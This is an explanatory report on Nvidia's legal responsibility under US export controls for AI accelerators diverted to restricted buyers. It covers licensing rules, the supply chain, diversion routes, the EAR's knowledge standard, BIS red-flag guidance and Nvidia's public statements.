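# Chipmaker responsibility for the diversion of AI accelerators to restricted buyers

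## How a restricted chip gets from Nvidia to its user

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of those in use, including the H100, the H200 and the GB300. US law requires a government licence to send the most capable of these chips to China and certain other destinations. Some have arrived there anyway, inside finished servers that travelled through third countries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

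Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer, place or use that its export terms do not allow. Several companies handle a chip between the factory and the user, and each might catch a diversion or miss it. How much of the job of catching diversions can fall to Nvidia depends on what it sees and controls along the way.

### Which chips need a licence

AI companies use accelerators first to build a model by processing enormous amounts of data (training), and then to answer users' requests with it (inference). American firms design the leading chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. Chinese chipmakers lag in design, but Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts more weight on their inability to produce as many advanced chips as China's AI companies want. That shortage makes export controls effective and smuggling profitable.

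The controls date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them a year later. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exporting civilian goods that also have military uses. Its stated aim in 2022 was to keep China from obtaining chips that could serve military modernisation, nuclear weapons work, intelligence analysis and surveillance, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

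The rules on what Nvidia may sell to China have changed several times since. The company designed a slower chip, the H20, to fall just under the limits. In April 2025 the government told it that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. The Trump administration reversed itself on the H20 within months, and in December 2025 announced that it would allow the far more powerful H200 as well. According to Khawam, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, reasoned that Washington keeps some leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, while a ban gives the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that no policy could allow such sales and still be enforceable and protect national security.

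The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters may now apply to send chips to China and Macau if the chips have a "total processing performance" (a measure of computing speed) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS judges each of these applications on its merits. Chips that reach either limit face a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS will refuse the application unless the exporter can persuade it otherwise.

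A second large change took effect on 19 November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS added five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion, and it began to require licences according to whom a data centre serves. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Where the chips are going | What US law requires |
|---|---|
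| China or Macau, H200 class or slower, shipped from the United States | A licence; BIS decides case by case |
| China or Macau, any faster chip, or any controlled chip shipped from a third country | A licence; presumption of denial |
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is | A licence; presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
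| A data centre anywhere that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold | A licence; BIS decides case by case |
| Countries in BIS's older risk groups, including the Gulf states | A licence |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Europe | No licence on account of the destination alone |

Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo face much the same bars as China, without the opening for the H200.

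### One order, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a Malaysian data-centre company with no parent company in China or the United States wants to buy 100 servers, each with eight H200s.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells them to a server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell, that builds them into complete computers. Huang told the senators that computer manufacturers buy the chips, combine them with other firms' components and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). Ownership ordinarily passes to the server maker with this first sale. If the server maker's plant is also in Taiwan, the sale needs no US licence, and the chips may never enter the United States. BIS still claims authority over them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers advanced chips that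 foreign factories make with American technology.

At this point Nvidia knows its buyer but may know little about that buyer's customers. In its accounts for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe. Making that estimate required some information about who the end customers are, but a share of revenue does not show where each server is.

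The server maker builds the machines and sells them to a reseller, which may be a distributor or a broker. It knows the serial numbers, the configuration and the delivery address. It also does the export paperwork, because the EAR ordinarily makes whoever sends the goods across a border responsible for it. A shipment from a plant in California is an export, and the server maker files an electronic declaration that names the consignee. A shipment from a plant in Taiwan is a "reexport", which needs no American customs filing, but the shipper must still get a BIS licence if the destination requires one.

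Since 19 November, an order like this has required an export license because the buyer is Malaysian and has no American parent company. Before then, no American official had reason to review it before the servers shipped. For years, then, screening on the first leg of a sale into Southeast Asia depended largely on buyers' answers to sellers' questions.

The reseller then either takes ownership of the servers or just earns a commission on the sale. From then on, the server maker relies mostly on the reseller's word for where the servers are going, often a signed statement of who will use them. If the reseller lies, it and the real buyer may be the only parties in the chain who know the true destination.

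Finally, the Malaysian company takes delivery of the servers, which it owns and runs. That makes it the end user, the organisation that operates the chip, even if its customers do all the computing remotely. It can see who those customers are, but the companies that sold it the hardware generally cannot. If it later sells the machines or ships them on, it becomes the exporter for that move and has to deal with BIS itself.

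Nvidia would have filed nothing with BIS for any of this. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain for the smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That explanation is more convincing for an order like this one than for sales with a short supply chain. Nvidia lists cloud providers and AI model makers among its direct customers, alongside distributors and server makers. When it sells to a cloud provider or model maker, it deals with the company that will run the chips.

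### Four ways to reach a Chinese user

When he opened the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott described companies using "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" to evade or violate the controls (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The legal standing of these arrangements differs considerably, and BIS permits another route.

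In a licensed sale, the applicant must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment. It must also certify that the Chinese recipient checks who its remote users are and what they will do with the chips, and give BIS a list of remote users in China or with a Chinese parent company. Only exports from the United States qualify. Shipments from third countries and transfers inside China still face the presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington noted in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 from a Taiwanese factory must therefore enter the United States, where it incurs a 25% tariff, before it can lawfully go to China.

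AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but Beijing has been restricting imports, and Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. If that count is right, most of those chips must belong to another period or sales channel, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price.

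Smuggling is diversion by deliberate concealment, such as false paperwork or a sham end user. In the hypothetical order, smuggling would mean that the Malaysian company was a shell and the servers went straight on to Shenzhen. Gerut reports that in March 2026 US authorities accused three people of inventing buyers in Thailand. Sending controlled chips to China this way was illegal before the 2026 rules and remains so.

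A chip can be diverted through resale even if nobody intended to deceive anyone when it was exported. The Malaysian company might buy servers in good faith, run them for a year, and then sell them because its business failed or a Chinese bidder offered more. The original export remains lawful, but the resale needs its own licence if the new buyer is in China or is a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, dates the requirement for subsidiaries to November 2023, and BIS restated it on 31 May 2026. Resale without the required licence is diversion, even if nobody hid anything. Selling the same machines to a Japanese bank would normally not require a licence.

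In remote rental, a Chinese developer pays the Malaysian company for time on the servers and sends its work over the internet, while the chips stay in the building named in the paperwork. Until November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no licence requirement written for ordinary commercial renting. Its May guidance told bona fide data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The November rule closed much of that gap. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments ("super intelligence" is the current administration's official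 term for AI).

A third law firm, Morrison Foerster, reads the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as now requiring a licence when a shipper knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. Nvidia's published speed for the H200 works out at about 15,800 points per chip, so the threshold is about 760 chips. The 100 servers in the example, with 800 chips, would just exceed it if Chinese customers rented them all.

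The new requirement does not cover smaller rentals or commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for online shoppers. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get the licence. Operators that already had such customers have a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". It is disputed whether all of these older contracts were lawful to begin with, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

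### Where Nvidia could know and where it could act

In a licensed sale, the licence application lists the Chinese recipient and its remote users before anything ships. A smuggler makes the order look ordinary, so Nvidia could detect the diversion only by noticing something wrong with its customer's customer or by learning afterwards that the servers were gone. If a buyer decides to resell chips only after ordering them, there may be nothing unusual about the order. A rented chip stays where it should be, so checking its location would not reveal a restricted user, and only the operator can see who is using it.

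A restricted buyer is a person or company that may not receive a chip without a US licence. Nvidia has the most power to act before the first sale, when it can refuse an order, ration supply or write conditions into the contract, but the final user may be three companies away at that point. After delivery Nvidia no longer owns the hardware, though it can withhold repairs and support, which a spokesperson told Gerut it does for diverted systems. The question is at which points between the first sale and the working data centre Nvidia could know that a chip is going to a restricted buyer, or serving a user the rules exclude, and at which of those points it could still do something about it.

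## What export law already requires of a chipmaker

The EAR give Nvidia and other chip designers the same duties as anyone else who handles controlled goods. Those duties depend on what the company did with a chip (exported it, sold it to someone who would export it, repaired it) and often on what it knew at the time. A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks the rules even if it did not know where the chip was going, whereas one that only sold the chip to the shipper will usually have broken them only if it knew.

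### Violations and what they cost

*§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* groups BIS's bans into ten general prohibitions. The first bars anyone from exporting a controlled item without a licence to a country for which BIS requires one. It makes no exception for honest mistakes. The third does the same for foreign-made goods that BIS claims authority over, such as a chip from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The fifth covers prohibited users and uses, and applies only to someone who "knowingly" supplies them.

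BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the violator knew of the violation, as long as the prohibition does not mention knowledge. Under this standard, called strict liability, a person can be liable without having known of the violation or been careless. In the leading case, *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the Commerce Department's enforcement office accused Iran Air of re-exporting American signal generators from Germany to Iran without permission. An administrative judge dismissed the charge because the office had not shown that the airline knew it was breaking the law. A senior Commerce official disagreed, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that civil penalties do not depend on knowledge.

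BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure, listed in eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, dates from January 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that it still applies because a government shutdown left officials without the October 2025 price index they needed to raise it. For AI servers, the transaction value matters far more. If the 100 servers in the earlier example sold for an illustrative $30 million, the maximum fine would be $60 million.

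BIS can also revoke licences and deny a company its export privileges. BIS's *Penalties* describes denial orders that bar a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and bar everyone else from taking part in export transactions with it. A full order would shut down most of Nvidia's foreign business, including its sales of chips made in Taiwan. BIS seems very unlikely to impose one, because Nvidia is the main supplier of America's AI companies.

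For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation and, for an individual, a maximum of 20 years in prison. That fine is small compared with the civil maximum, but a convicted company also forfeits the gross proceeds of the crime, which for the servers would be another $30 million.

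Under BIS's *Part 764*, liability extends beyond the person who ships the goods to anyone who causes, aids, abets, induces or permits someone else's violation. For a chipmaker, the most important open question is whether this liability requires knowledge. FedEx argued in court that Commerce had no power to penalise it on a strict-liability basis for helping with other people's violations, but it lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2022. According to JD Supra, the court found no "clear departure" from the statute and relied on *Iran Air*, which had treated "causing" a violation as a strict-liability offence.

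The court was deciding only whether Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, which is an easier test for the government to pass than whether its reading is the best one. FedEx was also a carrier, and moving goods is exactly what the rules regulate. Nvidia's only connection with a diverted server is often an earlier, lawful sale of a component. If that sale counted as "causing" or "aiding", Nvidia would be liable for every diverted chip, and the knowledge conditions that BIS wrote into its other prohibitions would be largely redundant. That reading seems unlikely, but no court has ruled it out.

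### What it means to "know"

Under the EAR, knowledge includes not only certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS infers that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids facts it might learn (usually called wilful blindness). An NYU post on BIS enforcement describes the high-probability test as an equal alternative to actual knowledge, so BIS does not have to find an incriminating email.

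BIS sets no numerical threshold for a "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the current definition includes neither change. BIS must therefore show what a company was aware of or deliberately avoided learning, and showing that it was careless is not enough.

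Suppose that one in five of a reseller's servers end up in China, and that Nvidia could have worked this out from trade records but never looked. A reasonable-person standard would let BIS ask whether a sensible company would have looked, but under the present definition BIS needs evidence that someone suspected diversion and chose not to check. Even if an analyst at Nvidia had calculated the figure, a one-in-five chance would be a doubtful basis for calling diversion highly probable in any particular order.

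Still, BIS has begun to use the full definition. A July 2025 settlement with an exporter of chip-design software, part of a $140 million resolution, depended on what the company had "reason to know", according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025).

Export Law Blog points out that the EAR's definition of knowledge also does not settle when a company, as opposed to someone who works there, knows something. BIS maintains that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so Nvidia could be treated as knowing a rumour that reached one salesperson in Singapore. Warnings from outside the firm count too. In a case against Unisol, a camera seller, BIS concluded that the company had knowledge because another company had notified it that the sale was illegal. GW Thompson Law objected that the charging letter did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the notice.

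The definition matters most in General Prohibition Ten, under which no one may sell, transfer, finance, store, forward or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation involving the item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. This applies even to people who never export anything. A Californian company breaks the rule if it sells to another Californian company that it knows plans an illegal export, and a technician breaks it by repairing a machine that they know was smuggled into the country. The law therefore already requires Nvidia to refuse repairs and support for systems it knows were diverted, which is the company's stated practice.

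A company that learns of someone else's violation does not have to tell the government. BIS states in Part 764's section on reporting that a person "may notify" its enforcement office, and that failing to do so does not violate a reporting requirement. Nvidia could discover that a reseller had sent servers to China, cut the reseller off and tell no one. But if Nvidia uncovers a significant violation of its own, BIS counts disclosure in its favour when setting the penalty, and counts a deliberate decision not to disclose against it.

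### BIS's know-your-customer steps

A know-your-customer duty, such as banks have, obliges a seller to establish who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. BIS uses the same name for its advice in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, but what it asks of exporters is more conditional. BIS introduces the advice by stating that it "does not change or interpret the EAR".

An exporter should first look for red flags, or signs that an order may be diverted, and ask about any it finds before shipping. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that would normally be financed, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination.

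BIS tells exporters that if there are no red flags, they have "no affirmative duty" to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer says, unless another part of the EAR expressly requires it. If there is a red flag, they must ask about the end use, the end user and the country of final destination.

Next the exporter weighs the answers. If they explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. An exporter that ships without a good explanation risks, in BIS's words, "having had 'knowledge'" of a violation. It can instead drop the deal, or send BIS all the information, for instance in a licence application, and wait.

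BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. Under a BIS rule, significant aggravating factors can lead the bureau to consider a case egregious and seek a considerably higher penalty. Companies must also have procedures for employees to report suspicious facts to senior officials who can evaluate them. BIS may treat the lack of such procedures as self-blinding too.

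The ban on self-blinding stops a company from cutting off information it ordinarily receives, but does not clearly require it to collect more. A chipmaker could reasonably defend never having asked server makers for their customers' names, but it would struggle to defend collecting the names for years and stopping once they became embarrassing. Nvidia would find it hard to claim that it never receives such information, because it has published an estimate of where its end customers are.

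One of the listed red flags could make the general rule much less favorable to chipmakers. BIS treats an order as suspicious when the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, especially for goods where the seller would typically know, and it gives "advanced computing items" as an example. A server maker that buys chips to build into machines for sale is never their end user. BIS's wording allows two readings. On the broad reading, Nvidia should resolve a red flag every time it sells chips to a server maker without knowing who will run them. On the narrow reading, the flag arises only where the seller would normally learn the user's identity, for instance because it installs the equipment, and a sale of chips for a server maker's general stock raises no suspicion.

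### What BIS has added for AI chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which listed 11 more red flags. Several would be useful to any compliance officer: the installation address is unknown, the buyer will not say where its parent company is, the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power and cooling to run the servers, or a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

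The first two flags are much broader. One covers customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other covers customers that did but whose imports have risen significantly since. Almost every large foreign buyer in the AI boom fits one of them. If either flag alone triggers the duty to inquire, the rule that a seller may take the customer's word rarely applies to AI chips. But BIS says only that the flags "can assist companies" in evaluating a customer, so exporters have to guess how much weight it would give either of these two on its own.

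BIS also lists seven checks that companies "should" make on new customers and cloud providers, particularly those outside a group of close American partners. The seller should find out when the customer was incorporated and who ultimately owns it, and seek a signed certification of the end user and end use. It should also ask the data centre to confirm in writing that the user may operate there and that the site can run the machines. Visiting the site, or hiring an independent auditor to do so, is a "best practice". Data centres of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny. An eight-chip H200 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site reaches 10 megawatts at about 1,000 servers, ten times the number in the Malaysian order.

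Most of this is consistent with BIS's older advice, according to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*. The suggestions most relevant to a chipmaker are that a customer planning to resell should name the next buyer, promise to comply with the EAR, and pass the same requirements on to its own customers. If everyone did so, every buyer of Nvidia's chips, down to the data centre, would have promised to comply. But BIS offers this as a best practice for companies to consider, and a smuggler could make the promise falsely.

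For licensed H200 sales to China, a company must ask questions even when nothing looks wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule requires the applicant to describe the Chinese recipient's customer checks and the site's physical security. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that military users and other prohibited parties will not get access. It must also verify that no one will pass the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of models trained on the chips to users who are not on the licence. The applicant may verify these things "through the ultimate consignee", which can mean asking the Chinese company whether it is complying.

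BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever method it chooses. According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the certifications face "significant verification challenges" because chips can move once they are inside China.

A licence applicant remains responsible after the chips ship. Under U.S. Code § 4819, anything a company tells Commerce in connection with a licence stays in effect. The company must write to the department immediately if it receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed or may change. This is stricter than the ordinary knowledge test, because a company cannot excuse itself by having missed the obvious. Oddly, Nvidia takes on duties that last beyond delivery when it obtains a licence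 to send H200s to Shenzhen, but hardly any when it sells the same chips to a server maker that ships them to Kuala Lumpur.

### The Malaysian order in six versions

Suppose the Malaysian company from the earlier example ordered its 100 servers in October 2026, before BIS required a licence for Malaysia. The servers ship from California to the company, which is a shell and sends them straight on to Shenzhen without a licence. The exporter could be Nvidia, selling complete servers abroad itself, or an American server maker that bought the chips from Nvidia and built the servers.

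| | Nvidia is the exporter | The server maker is the exporter |
|---|---|---|
| No red flag | Nvidia may rely on what the buyer told it. A civil penalty is possible on a literal reading of the rules. | The server maker is in that position. Nvidia made a lawful domestic sale. |
| Unresolved red flag | Nvidia risks a finding that it had knowledge, and a civil penalty. | The server maker runs that risk. Nvidia shares it only if the warning reached Nvidia too. |
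| Actual knowledge | Nvidia has made an unlicensed export to China. If it acted wilfully, it committed a crime. | Each company that knew has broken General Prohibition Ten, and each may face prosecution. |

An exporter deceived by a sham sale could still be penalised, because BIS's first general prohibition depends on the country of "ultimate destination", which in such a sale was China from the start. Read literally, the rule means that the exporter sent controlled chips to China without a licence, and good faith is no defence to a civil charge. BIS's advice that exporters without red flags "should be able to proceed" suggests that it would not normally bring such a case, but BIS states in the same document that the advice cannot change the rules. The exporter faces no such risk if a genuine buyer resells the servers later.

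In an example of the second row, the buyer could not confirm that its building had enough power for the servers, and nobody followed up. BIS would still have to prove that the chipmaker was aware of a high probability of diversion. A site that cannot power a megawatt of equipment is strong evidence of that, much stronger than a buyer being a young company with a thin website. Prosecutors would have a harder time than BIS, since an unanswered question seldom shows that anyone meant to break the law.

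If the server maker is the exporter, the second row depends on who received the warning. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the shipment, so the server maker must resolve the problem before shipping. BIS's advice concerns information "that comes to your firm", so Nvidia had nothing to resolve if it never learned of the doubt about the power supply. But if Nvidia's sales engineers had visited the site and found an empty shed, Nvidia could be aware of a high probability that the order was a sham. In that case, General Prohibition Ten would bar Nvidia from supplying chips for the order, even though it is not the exporter.

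Actual knowledge removes most of the difference between the two columns. If the buyer tells both companies in writing that the servers are going to Shenzhen, Nvidia has no legal advantage from having sold only components.

Under the November rule, shipping this order without a licence is a violation even if there are no red flags and the servers stay in Malaysia. The exporter must now describe the buyer and the end use to BIS, and must correct the description if it learns that the facts have changed. When Nvidia sells through a server maker, the server maker must meet these requirements, and Nvidia has no filing of its own to correct.

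### Can Nvidia leave the checking to others?

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 23 March 2026 that Nvidia's diligence responsibilities "cannot be waived or outsourced" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Days earlier, prosecutors had charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers worth about $510 million. The senators argued that if Nvidia could not detect the alleged scheme in Southeast Asia, it was "extremely implausible" that the company could police direct sales to China.

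The senators' claim is correct as far as it concerns Nvidia's own knowledge. A server maker's promise to screen its buyers does not protect Nvidia if Nvidia learns that the promise is worthless. But the senators base the claim on the advice against self-blinding and the definition of knowledge, which both concern facts that a company knows or avoids learning. They leave out BIS's statement, just before the self-blinding passage, that exporters have no duty to check what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag.

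Their own requests also count against the stronger reading. They asked Commerce to require "binding, independently auditable end-user commitments" in future licence applications for sales to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, which there would be little need for if the EAR already made Nvidia audit the whole chain. Warren was more careful and summarised the rules fairly on 1 June, when she wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of its audit committee that companies like Nvidia "may need to exercise heightened diligence" where there is a risk of diversion (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

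The EAR's text mostly supports the opposing reading, that chipmakers have no general duty to follow goods after a lawful sale. The duty to inquire arises only when there are red flags, General Prohibition Ten applies only to those who act with knowledge of a violation, and reporting other people's violations is voluntary. BIS can write a broader duty, as it has for chip foundries, and the bills in Congress to add duties for chipmakers would be largely redundant if a general duty already existed.

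The weak point in this reading is the word "lawful", because selling through a middleman does not make a sale lawful. In April 2026, BIS settled with a Californian manufacturer whose brushes had gone through distributors to two restricted Chinese companies, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). A sanctions case, *Epsilon*, goes further. Epsilon, a Californian maker of car audio equipment, sold about $3.4 million of goods to a company in Dubai, and the Treasury Department penalised it for having reason to know that the goods were meant for Iran, as LexBlog recounts. In 2017, the D.C. Circuit agreed that reason to know was enough, even without proof that the goods had arrived in Iran, but it faulted the Treasury for not explaining part of its decision, according to Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC's Broad Enforcement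 Authority on Exports to Iran* (2017).

*Epsilon* would be a worrying precedent for a chipmaker that exported directly to a doubtful reseller. It is a weaker precedent against one that sold to an American server maker, because Epsilon itself shipped to the Dubai company and the court was applying Iran sanctions, not the EAR. No court has decided how strong a chipmaker's suspicion must be when another company is the exporter, or whether ignoring the May 2025 guidance is itself evidence of conscious disregard.

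Unlike a company that makes a single sale, Nvidia also supplies the same server makers quarter after quarter and supports machines for years after delivery. It may have no duty to find out what became of last year's servers, but it can rely on that less as it learns more about where its chips have gone. If it learns that a server maker's customer sent servers to China, that is a red flag for the next order meant for the same customer. A request to service equipment that probably lacked a required licence is also on BIS's list of red flags.

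## What Nvidia has said it knows about where its chips go

Under US export law, a company's liability often depends on what it knew, so Nvidia's own statements are useful evidence. Since early 2025 the company has claimed that it knew of no diversion, that it could not follow its products after sale, and that many of the people who use them are not its customers. These claims concern knowledge, ability and duty respectively, and evidence against one may not disprove the others. Lawyers closely check the wording of annual reports and testimony to Congress because false statements in either can lead to prosecution, whereas a chief executive talking to a reporter has more room to be wrong.

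### Singapore in the accounts

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia broke down its revenue by where it billed customers. Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, gives the totals as $61.3 billion for the United States, $23.7 billion for Singapore, $20.6 billion for Taiwan and $17.1 billion for China, out of about $130 billion. Singapore was the second-largest market by billing location, with 18% of revenue. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that its shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue.

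Two per cent of $130 billion is $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of the goods that Nvidia billed to Singapore went somewhere else. This does not show that they went to China, because the same gap between billing and shipping would appear if an American cloud company bought servers through a Singapore subsidiary and installed them in Ohio.

The figures also do not rule out diversion. Nvidia's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), lists server makers, system integrators and distributors as the direct customers of its data-centre business. These companies then pass the chips on to others. If Nvidia sent chips to a plant in Taiwan, and the finished servers went on to Malaysia and then Shenzhen, Nvidia's records could correctly show a delivery to Taiwan.

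The figures show that Nvidia kept track of first deliveries and knew that the billing address was a poor guide to them. This counts against part of the argument in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, where the strategic analyst Caro (2026) cites the Singapore figures as a sign that Nvidia's business never required it to know where chips ended up. Caro is probably right about the business model, since Nvidia got paid wherever the servers went. But reporting revenue by billing address is an accounting choice that reveals little about what the company's export staff could look up.

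In its fiscal 2026 accounts, Nvidia changed the table to sort revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters, and warned that the end customer and the shipping location may be different. This is more useful for export control in one respect, because a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary should now count as Chinese, and US licensing rules also look to the parent company. But the new table shows even less about where the hardware is, and a shell company that hides its Chinese owner would still appear under the wrong country.

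### May 2025: "cannot track" and "no evidence"

Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published on 5 May. Bill Foster, a Democratic lawmaker from Illinois and former particle physicist, wanted to make chipmakers verify the location of their chips. He said the technology to do so was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts told Reuters the same, and two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations said Google already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres.

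Nvidia was denying that it had this ability, but it seems to have meant something narrower than the report implied. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* traces the remark to 2024, when Nvidia was answering questions about second-hand Jetsons, small computers for robots and other devices. A comment about used Jetsons may not reflect the company's considered position on servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Nvidia declined to comment for the Reuters story, where it could have explained the difference.

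The claim plausibly described what Nvidia did at the time, because nobody had put location checks into broad use on chips sold to other companies. But it soon stopped being accurate about what Nvidia could do. By the end of 2025, the company had confirmed to Wccftech that it had built optional software that indicates the country where a chip is running.

On 17 May 2025 Huang made a much stronger claim, telling Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He gave two reasons. First, Nvidia's newest system, Grace Blackwell, holds up to 72 accelerators and weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. Second, buyers knew that diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying from Nvidia, so they monitored themselves "very carefully".

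Huang's argument about weight rules out only a minor form of smuggling. HotHardware mentions reports of people hiding chips among live lobsters and inside fake baby bumps, which nobody could do with a Grace Blackwell rack. But smugglers who use false paperwork can send a two-ton rack by ordinary freight. Huang's example also left out most of the controlled chips then in circulation. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and two people with a trolley can move it.

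His argument about incentives is better. A large cloud company that expects to buy from Nvidia for the next decade would be foolish to risk its supply for one illegal sale. But the argument does not apply to a company set up last year to place a few orders and disappear.

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion, prosecutors in Singapore had already charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Those allegations were unproved, and Huang could have defended his statement if he meant that nobody had shown Nvidia proof. But BIS had published its list of red flags for AI chips four days before he spoke, which suggests that the agency thought diversion was a current problem. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS and responsible for enforcing the controls, publicly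 contradicted Huang by telling Congress that chip smuggling was happening.

Huang also had a policy to defend. President Trump had just decided to cancel a Biden-era rule meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Huang welcomed the decision and called limits on American technology abroad "precisely wrong". The rule would have been harder to criticise if chips were reaching China that way, though this does not make his claim false.

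### July 2025: smuggled chips as a bad investment

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China despite the tighter controls. Nvidia replied that building data centres out of smuggled products was "a losing proposition", technically and economically, because data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. The company did not repeat its earlier claim that there was no evidence of diversion.

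This statement claimed that smuggling is not worthwhile and presented Nvidia's refusal of support as a deterrent. It did not deny knowledge or ability. Losing support does make the chips less useful, since large clusters break down often and a buyer without the manufacturer's help will lose computing time, but the chips are still worth something. Reuters found the same month that small firms in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips. Buyers who had paid a premium for smuggled servers had presumably allowed for some breakdowns, and they may have had no lawful way to buy anything as good.

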